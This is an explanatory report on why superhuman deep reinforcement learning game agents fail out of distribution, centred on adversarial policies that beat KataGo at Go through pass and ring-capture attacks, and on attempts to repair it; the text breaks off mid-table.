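# Out-of-distribution failures of deep reinforcement learning agents, and whether narrow superhuman performance generalises

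## Deep reinforcement learning, training distributions and the meaning of "superhuman"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that are followed by more reward. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the part that learns is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Such programs have beaten the best human players at Go and, more recently, at the board wargame Stratego. Some of them also fail badly in positions that a beginner would handle. Researchers call these positions out of distribution, meaning that training never or almost never produced them. How far skill generalises beyond the situations seen in training is an old question in the field, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines skill and generalisation.

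### How a game-playing agent learns

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a board or a screen image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. In a board game the reward usually comes only at the end, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The total reward over a game is called the return, and the rule the agent uses to pick actions is called its policy.

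Go programs typically have a network with two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes these outputs for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Other programs use a separate network for each output.

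The training games come from self-play, in which the agent plays copies of itself. The agent needs no teacher or human games, and its opponent improves at the same rate.

A single pass through the policy network does not look ahead, so the program adds tree search. From the current position, it follows a sequence of moves and replies, favouring moves with a high policy probability and moves that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move along the path. Each round counts as one visit, and after hundreds or thousands of visits the program plays a move with many visits. By then, a capture that looks attractive at first but loses a large group four moves later will have a poor average. In KataGo, the policy output is trained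 to match the result of the search and the value output to predict the winner, so later searches start from better estimates.

A weakness of search is that it corrects the network only in the states it explores, and the network's own probabilities largely determine which states those are.

### What training maximises

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of training as an expected return. Let c be a context, for instance one level of a video game. Let p(c) be the share of training that takes place in it, and R(π, c) the average return of policy π there. Training searches for the policy with the largest

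J(π) = Σ p(c) × R(π, c)

where the sum runs over all contexts. The shares p(c) together make up the training distribution.

If J is computed once over the training contexts and once over contexts kept back for testing, the difference is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = J(π) in training − J(π) in testing

An agent that averages 90 points on its training levels and 60 on new ones has a generalisation gap of 30. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a standard training method for simulated robots scored high in its training environments and much lower in test environments whose physics differed slightly. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and so might a mediocre agent whose test levels happened to be easy. They therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score,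 not in its place. They also distinguish between tests on new levels from the same source as the training levels and tests on levels from a different source. Only the latter are strictly out of distribution, and they are usually harder.

The same weighting applies to positions within a game. Suppose that a certain kind of position arises in a share q of training games. Let A be the agent's win rate in all other games and B its win rate in the games where the position arises. Then its overall win rate is

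J = (1 − q) × A + q × B

If q is one in a million and the agent goes from always winning these games to always losing them, J falls by one millionth. A gain of 0.0001 percentage points in all the other games makes up for it. Training adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises J, and the rare games' contribution to that adjustment is also multiplied by q, so it is almost negligible compared with the contribution of the other games. In self-play, q also depends on the agent, because once the agent has learned to avoid a kind of position, that position stops appearing in its training games.

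The formula shows only that training puts almost no pressure on the network to play rare positions well. The agent may still play them well, because the same parameters are used for every position and what the network learns in common positions may carry over to rare ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a possible out-of-distribution failure in Go. The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. Its policy network alone, without search, won every game against two older Go programs. They then trained a second agent only to beat it. That agent played on until the board was almost full and both sides passed, which ends a game of Go, and the scoring gave the attacker the win. AlphaZero's value network had predicted a win until the very end, and rated the final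 pass as a certain win (1.0). In one instance, deeper search lowered the figure to 0.23, but by then the move had so many visits that the program played it anyway. The researchers' best guess is that boards like this had appeared only at the start of self-play, and that the network had since forgotten how they end. The loss depends on a scoring convention common in computer Go. As the researchers note, human players would have removed the doomed stones before counting and given the game to AlphaZero.

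### Average case and worst case

Because J is an average, an agent can have a good J and still do terribly in some situations. This may be tolerable for a warehouse robot if those situations really are rare. But an opponent who knows of a weak position can aim for it in every game, which raises q in the formula from one in a million to nearly one.

Game theory has a measure for this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game, v*, is the result when both sides play perfectly. The best response to a policy π is the opponent that does most damage to it. The exploitability of π is the shortfall:

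exploitability(π) = v* − (result of π against its best response)

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a match can fail to reveal that a player is exploitable. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the value of the game is 0. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time, while a player who chooses uniformly at random has an exploitability of 0. Yet these two players tie in the long run. Timbers and colleagues found a milder version of this in Leduc poker, a toy form of the card game. A program very close to perfect play beat a weak learned agent but won only about 30% of what a best response could have won, because near-perfect play is safe and does not try to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

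Exploitability does not always distinguish strong agents from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness.

Computing the exact best response requires searching the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has around 10^170. Researchers instead approximate the best response by freezing the agent, which makes it a fixed part of the environment, and training a second agent to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker is called an adversarial policy and the frozen agent its victim. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability,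 but a failed attack proves much less. In chess, the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained could beat an early version of their program but not later ones. They attributed the failures to the attacker never winning a game it could learn from.

Self-play trains each copy of an agent to exploit weaknesses in the other, which can reduce those weaknesses without eliminating them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, as Wang and colleagues note, but real networks with finite training have no such guarantee. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tracked how exploitable an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker was during training. In a small three-player version, attackers won about 1 unit per round from an early copy of the agent and about 0.25 from later copies.

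### How a program comes to be called superhuman

Claims that an agent is "superhuman" usually rest on matches against strong people, or on ratings computed from matches, rather than on exploitability. The most common rating system is Elo, which predicts the score between two players from the difference in their ratings. The Go program ELF OpenGo is considered superhuman because it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo. Such results are averages over the opponents faced and the positions reached. They are good evidence about similar play but much weaker evidence about positions that none of those opponents had a reason to seek, and an amateur has since beaten KataGo.

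*VGC-Bench* (2025), a project on competitive Pokémon battles, shows that a highly rated agent can still perform very badly in the worst case. The project's best agent won games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The project also trained an attacker against the highest-rated agent in each of four settings. After 3 million training steps, all four attackers were winning about 100% of their games.

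Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, has the most impressive recent claim to being superhuman. Each side in Stratego arranges 40 pieces in secret, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues trained Ataraxos on 163 million games of self-play for a few thousand dollars, and describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

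Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would play a fixed strategy. He had three weeks and a bonus for each win or draw, so he had good reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This moves the test some way from the average case towards the worst case. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, shows why this matters. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on a website, against opponents who did not know they were facing a machine. At the 2023 world championship, where it played as a demonstration, it won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

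Still, twenty games is a short search compared with a trained attacker's. The 163 million training games also do not cover all of Stratego's possible arrangements of pieces, which number more than 10^33. A kind of position that arises once in a billion games would have had about a 15% chance of appearing at all during that training.

Ataraxos infers the opponent's hidden pieces with a separate network trained only on self-play games. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of this network during training, a standard remedy for over-specialisation, so that it would cope better with people, who play very differently from Ataraxos. The program's search also penalises moves that stray too far from those the main network would have chosen. With this penalty, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1733, because it found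 moves that worked against Ataraxos's own habits but not against other opponents.

### Three senses of "generalise"

People who argue about whether deep reinforcement learning agents generalise are often arguing about different things.

Rare-situation generalisation means keeping one's skill in unusual situations within the same task and under the same rules. For example, a cook might lose power when his soup is half done. The recipe and the kitchen are the same, but he has never been in this situation before, and he may or may not still be able to make a decent soup. Exploitability is mostly a failure of this kind of generalisation, since an adversarial policy follows the rules and wins by reaching positions that training covered poorly.

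On holiday he makes the soup in a rented flat, with an induction hob and unfamiliar pans. This is altered-task generalisation, where the look, layout or rules of the task have changed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides part of this category into changes in how the world responds to an action and changes in what earns reward. The induction hob is an example of the first kind, and a guest who cannot eat salt is an example of the second.

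In cross-task generalisation, skill learned on some tasks improves performance on different ones. This would occur, for example, if ten years of making soup made a cook better at baking bread than he would otherwise have been.

Success in one sense is weak evidence for success in another. For example, a cook who copes easily with a power cut may be very bad at baking bread.

A fourth thing often called generalisation, and easily confused with the other three, is a training method's success on new games. Zewe writes that Ataraxos also beat top players at games with different rules, which shows how it can be "generalized". Sokota and colleagues applied their training method afresh to Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces a side, and to the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, and gave all the resulting programs the same name. The method's success on these games is a real achievement, but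 no trained network had to play a game it had not trained on.

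## A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

The best-documented case of an agent failing to generalise to rare situations comes from Go. KataGo plays far better than any human, but Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats it in nearly every game but loses to beginners. One member of the team, a strong amateur, then studied that program's games and learned to beat KataGo himself. KataGo's weakness involves one unusual shape, a large ring of connected stones, and readers need only a few of Go's rules to understand it.

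### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, and White receives a few extra points because Black moves first.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four moves.

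A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, and players call it alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone played into either one dies at once because the other eye still gives the group a liberty. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even if its stones stay on the board until the game ends. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the one with more liberties usually captures the other. Strong players therefore spend much of their effort judging, many moves in advance, which groups will live and how many liberties each has.

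### KataGo's strength in ordinary play

In July 2026 KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world. Shin won the match 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap. Go Magic notes in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the handicap and the time limits helped even the chances. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). It ran on four consumer graphics cards.

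KataGo won the first game, on 17 July, by resignation. Shin said afterwards that its third move had undone all his preparation. Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, as 천 reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). On 21 July he won the deciding game by 11.5 points. He started that game with an 18.5-point lead and protected it by avoiding fights, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match, even with two handicap stones.

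Shin, the best human player, needed a head start of 18.5 points to win two games out of three, but several headlines left the handicap out. They include PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), which credits Shin with being the first human to break through KataGo's wall. The summary beneath the 서울신문 headline does mention the two stones, but a reader who sees only the headlines would conclude that the best human has caught up with KataGo. Amateurs had also been beating KataGo without a handicap for more than three years by exploiting the ring, so PC Gamer's article is wrong to call Shin the first person to beat it.

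Three games against one player are only a rough measure, and Wang and colleagues attacked an earlier version, the strongest KataGo network available in 2022. They estimated its strength by linking its results against other programs to ELF OpenGo's wins over professionals. By this estimate, the network plays like a weak professional without search, overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits per move, and has an Elo rating of about 4,500 at 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The estimate assumes that if a program beats another program that beats professionals, it would beat professionals too. This assumption is reasonable in ordinary play but fails badly for the attack.

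### Training an opponent for one program

The victim is a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see its outputs, but cannot inspect its parameters. In the game itself, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with nearly the same procedure as KataGo's own. In self-play, a program can learn from both sides' moves, but here the training data came only from the adversary's turns because the aim was to exploit the victim, not to imitate it.

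The search needed a larger change. A program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy network, which would be a mistake against an opponent that plays quite differently. So the adversary's search drew the victim's moves from the victim's policy network, and used its own network only for its own moves. The search could then favour a move even if there was a good answer to it, provided KataGo's network was unlikely to choose that answer.

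This method models the victim as playing without search. The researchers also tried running the victim's full search inside the adversary's search, which predicts the victim's moves better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The simpler method was good enough for most of the experiments.

The researchers started the adversary's network from random values, partly so that it would explore unusual ways of playing instead of becoming a stronger version of KataGo. But a random network loses every game to a strong opponent, and it learns little from wins and losses if it never wins. KataGo's training method helped because it also teaches the network to predict things like who will own each point of the board, so the adversary could learn even from games it lost. The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents, drawn from the old networks that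 KataGo's developers publish. The adversary began against an early, weak network and moved on to a later one once it won more than half its games. When it could beat the strongest network, the researchers gave the victim more and more search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072.

A program that beat KataGo by being better at Go would reveal no particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that could beat KataGo but would lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats human experts.

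### Winning by passing

The first adversary learned to take one corner, leave the rest of the board to KataGo, place a few stones in KataGo's area and pass. KataGo then passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points.

The adversary wins because of how the game is scored. KataGo trained under several sets of rules, most often a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go. Under these rules, an empty region counts for a player only if it borders stones of that player's colour alone. The adversary's stray stones border KataGo's huge region, so the empty points there count for neither player, while the adversary's corner counts in full. KataGo could have won easily by playing on and capturing the stray stones.

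The pass attack won 99.9% of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attack took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last stone, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by 134 points, when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

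Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because human players would have judged KataGo the winner, as they would have judged AlphaZero in Timbers and colleagues' attack. Gleave, McLean and colleagues reply in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that KataGo has no inherent notion of how people settle a game, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents. The sceptics have a point about practical importance, but the result is still valid as a test of generalisation because KataGo lost under rules it had trained on.

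A more serious limitation is that a little search defeats the attack. At 8 visits per move, KataGo won about 85% of its games against the standard version of this adversary, and at 32 visits the adversary could not beat it. The pass attack therefore provides evidence about KataGo's network without search, but little about the superhuman program.

The researchers also found a simple patch, which stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched program has to move, and another adversary learned to set up such standoffs.

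### Winning by surrounding a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a very different adversary, which uses a cyclic attack. One of its games, with KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits per move, shows how the attack works.

The adversary opened badly, and by move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. From move 20 the adversary built a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which any good player would call dead. KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around the square, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. For more than a hundred moves KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere each time. At move 189 the adversary closed the last escape, and KataGo lost the ring and the game.

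In a typical game of this kind, the value network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% almost throughout. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The win rates are high even against a great deal of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
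| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The victim in the first two rows had the patch against passing. The adversary also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched victim at 4,096 visits, so the patch does not explain the losses. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 58% and 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable for a weak player, since a search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

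Training the adversary took at most about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, though much more than the pass attack required. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

About two-fifths of the way through training, the adversary was winning when KataGo played without search. It did so by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That attack failed almost completely when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Capturing rings became the adversary's main method somewhat later, and it learned to set traps that worked against a searching opponent only towards the end of training. KataGo's network had trouble with several kinds of large group, but its weakness with rings was the one that remained when it used search.

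The adversary is a very poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, according to *Human games*, a collection of records on the project's website. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. These games were not quite a fair test, because the adversary's search predicted people's moves as if KataGo were playing them. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much, because the adversary does not work well even against some older versions of KataGo.

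### Why more search helps so little

Search can miss the danger even though the capture is only a few moves away. If a line of search stops before the capture, the value network still rates the ring as safe, and the network's move probabilities do little to steer the search through the correct sequence to the end.

To measure this, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more search in those positions. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. In full games, a victim with more search might do better only because it forms fewer rings or because the adversary predicts its moves less accurately. Testing single positions rules out both explanations, so more search does help KataGo judge the rings themselves.

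However, those ten games came from an adversary that had never trained against KataGo using more than 256 visits. The fully trained adversary set deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo using ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier games. The two extra moves matter because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with each additional move.

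The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits in each, around a hundred times as many as programs use in typical tournaments against each other. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). It won less often than against KataGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponents'. Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of such games.

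Better evidence that the weakness is widespread comes from Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team. He studied the adversary's games and then played without any help from a computer. His recipe had four parts:

- build a small group and let the program surround it, so that the surrounding stones form a ring;
- surround the ring from outside;
- make the capture certain before the program defends;
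- keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

On the same public server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points left to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also won after giving JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap. *Human games* notes that a top human player with that handicap would beat any opponent virtually every time. By comparison, Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap to have a fair chance against KataGo.

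Other players have since used the ring to beat the programs FineArt and Sai. People can learn the attack and adapt it to new opponents, so it cannot depend on a memorised sequence of moves or a fragile pattern of stones that only a computer could find. KataGo and similar programs misjudge a class of positions simple enough for a person to describe in a sentence.

### Inside KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the misjudgement in the activations of KataGo's network, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing its outputs. Each layer has 256 board-sized grids of these numbers, called channels.

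The researchers prepared pairs of almost identical positions. In one position the ring was closed, and in the other it was broken by a small change, such as swapping the colour of a single stone. They chose changes that did not affect the best move, the fate of any group or which player was ahead. A sound evaluation would barely differ between the two positions, but many versions of KataGo rated them very differently.

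The activations for the two positions were fairly similar in the early layers. At layer 26 of about 40, a few channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they took a position whose ring was already broken and swapped a stone that did not affect the ring, and the strong difference in those channels disappeared.

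These channels clearly respond to closed rings, but the error may start before layer 26. The network and its retrained version had already begun to diverge several layers earlier, most visibly around layer 21. The researchers also only observed the channels. Changing them directly to see whether KataGo's judgement improved would have been a stronger test.

### Wu's explanation: liberties counted twice

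David Wu, who created KataGo, offered a more specific explanation in comments on the internet forum LessWrong. It starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours at each layer. Information from farther away must pass from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time.

Suppose such a network has to count the liberties of a long group. An easy method to learn would be to pass a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. Similar totals travel in the other directions, and each stone can then add its own liberties to the totals arriving from all sides.

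This gives the right answer for a line of stones or a branching group, because there is only one route between any two stones and each liberty is counted exactly once. A ring has two routes between any two stones, one in each direction. Worse, nothing in the running total records where it began, so after going all the way round it continues for another lap and adds the same liberties again.

A small example, invented for this report, shows the size of the error. Twelve stones form either a line or a ring around a square of four enemy stones. They have three liberties between them, each touching a single stone. The example follows the liberty count that reaches one stone with no liberties of its own. In the line, one of the three liberties lies to the left of that stone and two lie to its right.

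| Shape | Steps taken | Total from one side | Total from the other | Stone's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring | 11 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Ring | 23 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

After 11 steps on the ring, each running total has passed all the other stones, so all three liberties are counted from both sides. After 23 steps, each total has gone around the ring once more. The opponent can capture the ring in three moves, but the count implies 12, so defending looks like a wasted move. If an enemy stone replaces one of the ring's stones that has no liberties, the totals stop at the gap and the count returns to 3.

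Wu describes two ways the network could count a group's liberties. The first is to take the size of the set of empty points next to the group. The second is to compute a sum in which a stone adds its own liberties to its neighbours' sums, which are computed the same way, moving outwards without turning back, with a correction for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The set is more elegant mathematically, but unlike the sum it requires a record of which points have already been counted. The two methods agree in almost every position of ordinary play, but the sum can go wrong when the stones form a loop. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure for branching structures and forget to check for loops.

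Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because they are extremely common and a few layers suffice to recognise the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and says that among top professionals a notable case comes up only every few years and tends to make the Go news. A network that learned to count such rings correctly would use up capacity for very little benefit.

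Another commenter doubted that this fully explained the failure, since KataGo does solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles such problems when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. Across many positions, breaking the ring removed the error even when the stones inside remained surrounded, and it made no difference whether the liberties lay inside or outside. He also tested three other convolutional programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all badly misjudged the rings.

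KataGo's network does not have to work out liberties entirely by itself, because a hand-written routine includes liberty counts in its input. So if Wu is right, the double counting must affect something the network computes later, such as how safe a large group will be after several more moves. The experiments on broken rings also fit this version of his explanation, but they show only that the closed ring matters, and other mechanisms that fail on rings would produce the same results.

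Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea that the network's design and the scarcity of examples together explain the failure, but he stressed that he had no direct confirmation that the network counts in this way. He also did not know whether a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would avoid the problem. Researchers have since tested this.

### What a rare weakness costs

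Wu's estimate of 0.1% makes it possible to work out how much the weakness matters in ordinary play. For a player rated D Elo points above its opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Take two programs of equal strength, each scoring 0.5 against the other, and give one of them the blind spot. Suppose that a dangerous ring arises in 0.1% of their games and that the program with the blind spot now loses all of those games when it used to win half. Its score becomes

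0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.4995

which corresponds to a loss of 0.35 Elo points. Even if it would otherwise have won every one of those games, the loss would be only 0.7 points.

A drop of 0.0005 is almost impossible to notice, because chance alone moves the score in a match of n games by about 0.5/√n. The drop would stand out clearly only after some four million games. This helps explain why, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness before they did, even though players, including professionals, had been able to use KataGo since 2019.

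The figure is also a reason for some caution about saying that KataGo had "never seen" rings. If 0.1% of the roughly 57 million games its network trained on contained a dangerous ring, that would be 57,000 games, and even a rate a hundred times lower would leave several hundred. The problem may well have come up many times in training, but solving it would hardly have improved the network's results.

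Rings are common in games against the cyclic adversary. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost, and even in those KataGo always formed a ring or came within one stone of forming one. In the formula from the previous section, q rises from at most 0.001 to nearly 1, so KataGo's overall win rate is close to its win rate in ring positions. KataGo won 4.3% of games at 4,096 visits. Between two ordinary players, that score would indicate that the winner was about 540 Elo points stronger, but the adversary plays like a novice.

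## Attempts to repair KataGo

After Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack, KataGo's developer David Wu began adding ring positions to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested his repair and two of their own. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original attack. None of the three defences lost more than a few percent of games to the original adversary, but all failed against adversaries trained to beat them.

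Any Go program loses to a strong enough opponent, so these tests need a standard other than whether the program ever loses. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary, and how quickly the program's results improve when it searches more. A copy of the victim wins half its games against the victim, so an attack is only informative if it takes much less computing power than the victim's own training. The team measures computing power in GPU-days, each equal to a day of work by one V100 graphics processor. They estimate that the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took 21,681 GPU-days to train.

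### Starting self-play from ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's play. This raised q in the earlier formula, the share of training games in which a dangerous ring arises. Go players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too. The share of games started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

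Wu had already used this method on other rare situations. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence in the corner, and extra training games from those positions eventually corrected the fault. Fixing its play around rings took longer. In 2023, Wu explained why in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. He said the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. He expected successive networks to improve in progressively earlier positions.

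By the end of 2023 the original adversary could no longer win. But Wang and colleagues had already trained it further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then continued its training against the strongest network of December 2023, which had received about three times as much training on ring positions. This version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that Wu's repair had reduced the number of rings that still worked against KataGo.

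In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary to the training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The team then trained a new adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary builds a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team, learned this version easily. He used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The previous adversary's ring had taken him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

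Training the existing adversary to use the larger ring took another 293 GPU-days. KataGo's training between the start of the repair and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of that went into ring positions, Wu's repair received roughly 55 GPU-days, about a fifth of what the last attack on it used. These results therefore show that a small amount of training on ring positions is not enough, but a larger amount might be.

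### The gift attack

The team also trained a new adversary against the December 2023 network. They started from an early copy of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings, hoping it would find something new. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits without using a ring, and its training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

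The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. KataGo, for no good reason, adds a stone to one of its own inside the adversary's area, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added the stone. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, which saves a group that had been dead.

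*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206 it repeatedly offered pairs of stones, at first harmlessly. The offer at move 344 revived a dead group, and another at move 366 lost KataGo the game.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that they forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's 2024 blog post, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. He adds that the choice of superko rule almost never affects who wins, and that the same shape often arises in real games through a different order of moves that makes it harmless. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

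The gift attack does its damage within two or three moves, so search finds the danger much more easily than it finds a doomed ring. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo used a single visit. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so his repair probably did not create the weakness. After he added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. It is unclear whether a modified gift attack would still work, because the team trained its next adversary from one that already built rings.

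### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Writing positions by hand works only for attacks that somebody has already found, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the original KataGo as the victim and the original adversary. They trained the victim against a frozen adversary until the victim's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved victim, and repeated this for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary, far more than the share of KataGo's own training devoted to rings. The rest were self-play, to preserve its ordinary skill.

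The victim usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it could still defend against the earlier ones. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack. The website's main page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the ease of stopping any fixed attack as the one positive signal in the results. The training lowered the final victim's ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but left it clearly superhuman.

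The team then tested this victim against three adversaries it had not trained against. One came from the ninth round of attack. The other two started from versions of the original adversary and never played the intermediate victims, so they are closer to what an outsider might train. The team named them "atari", after the Go term for threatening to capture a group on the next move, and "stall", because it opens by passing several times.

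| Adversary | Total training cost (GPU-days) | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
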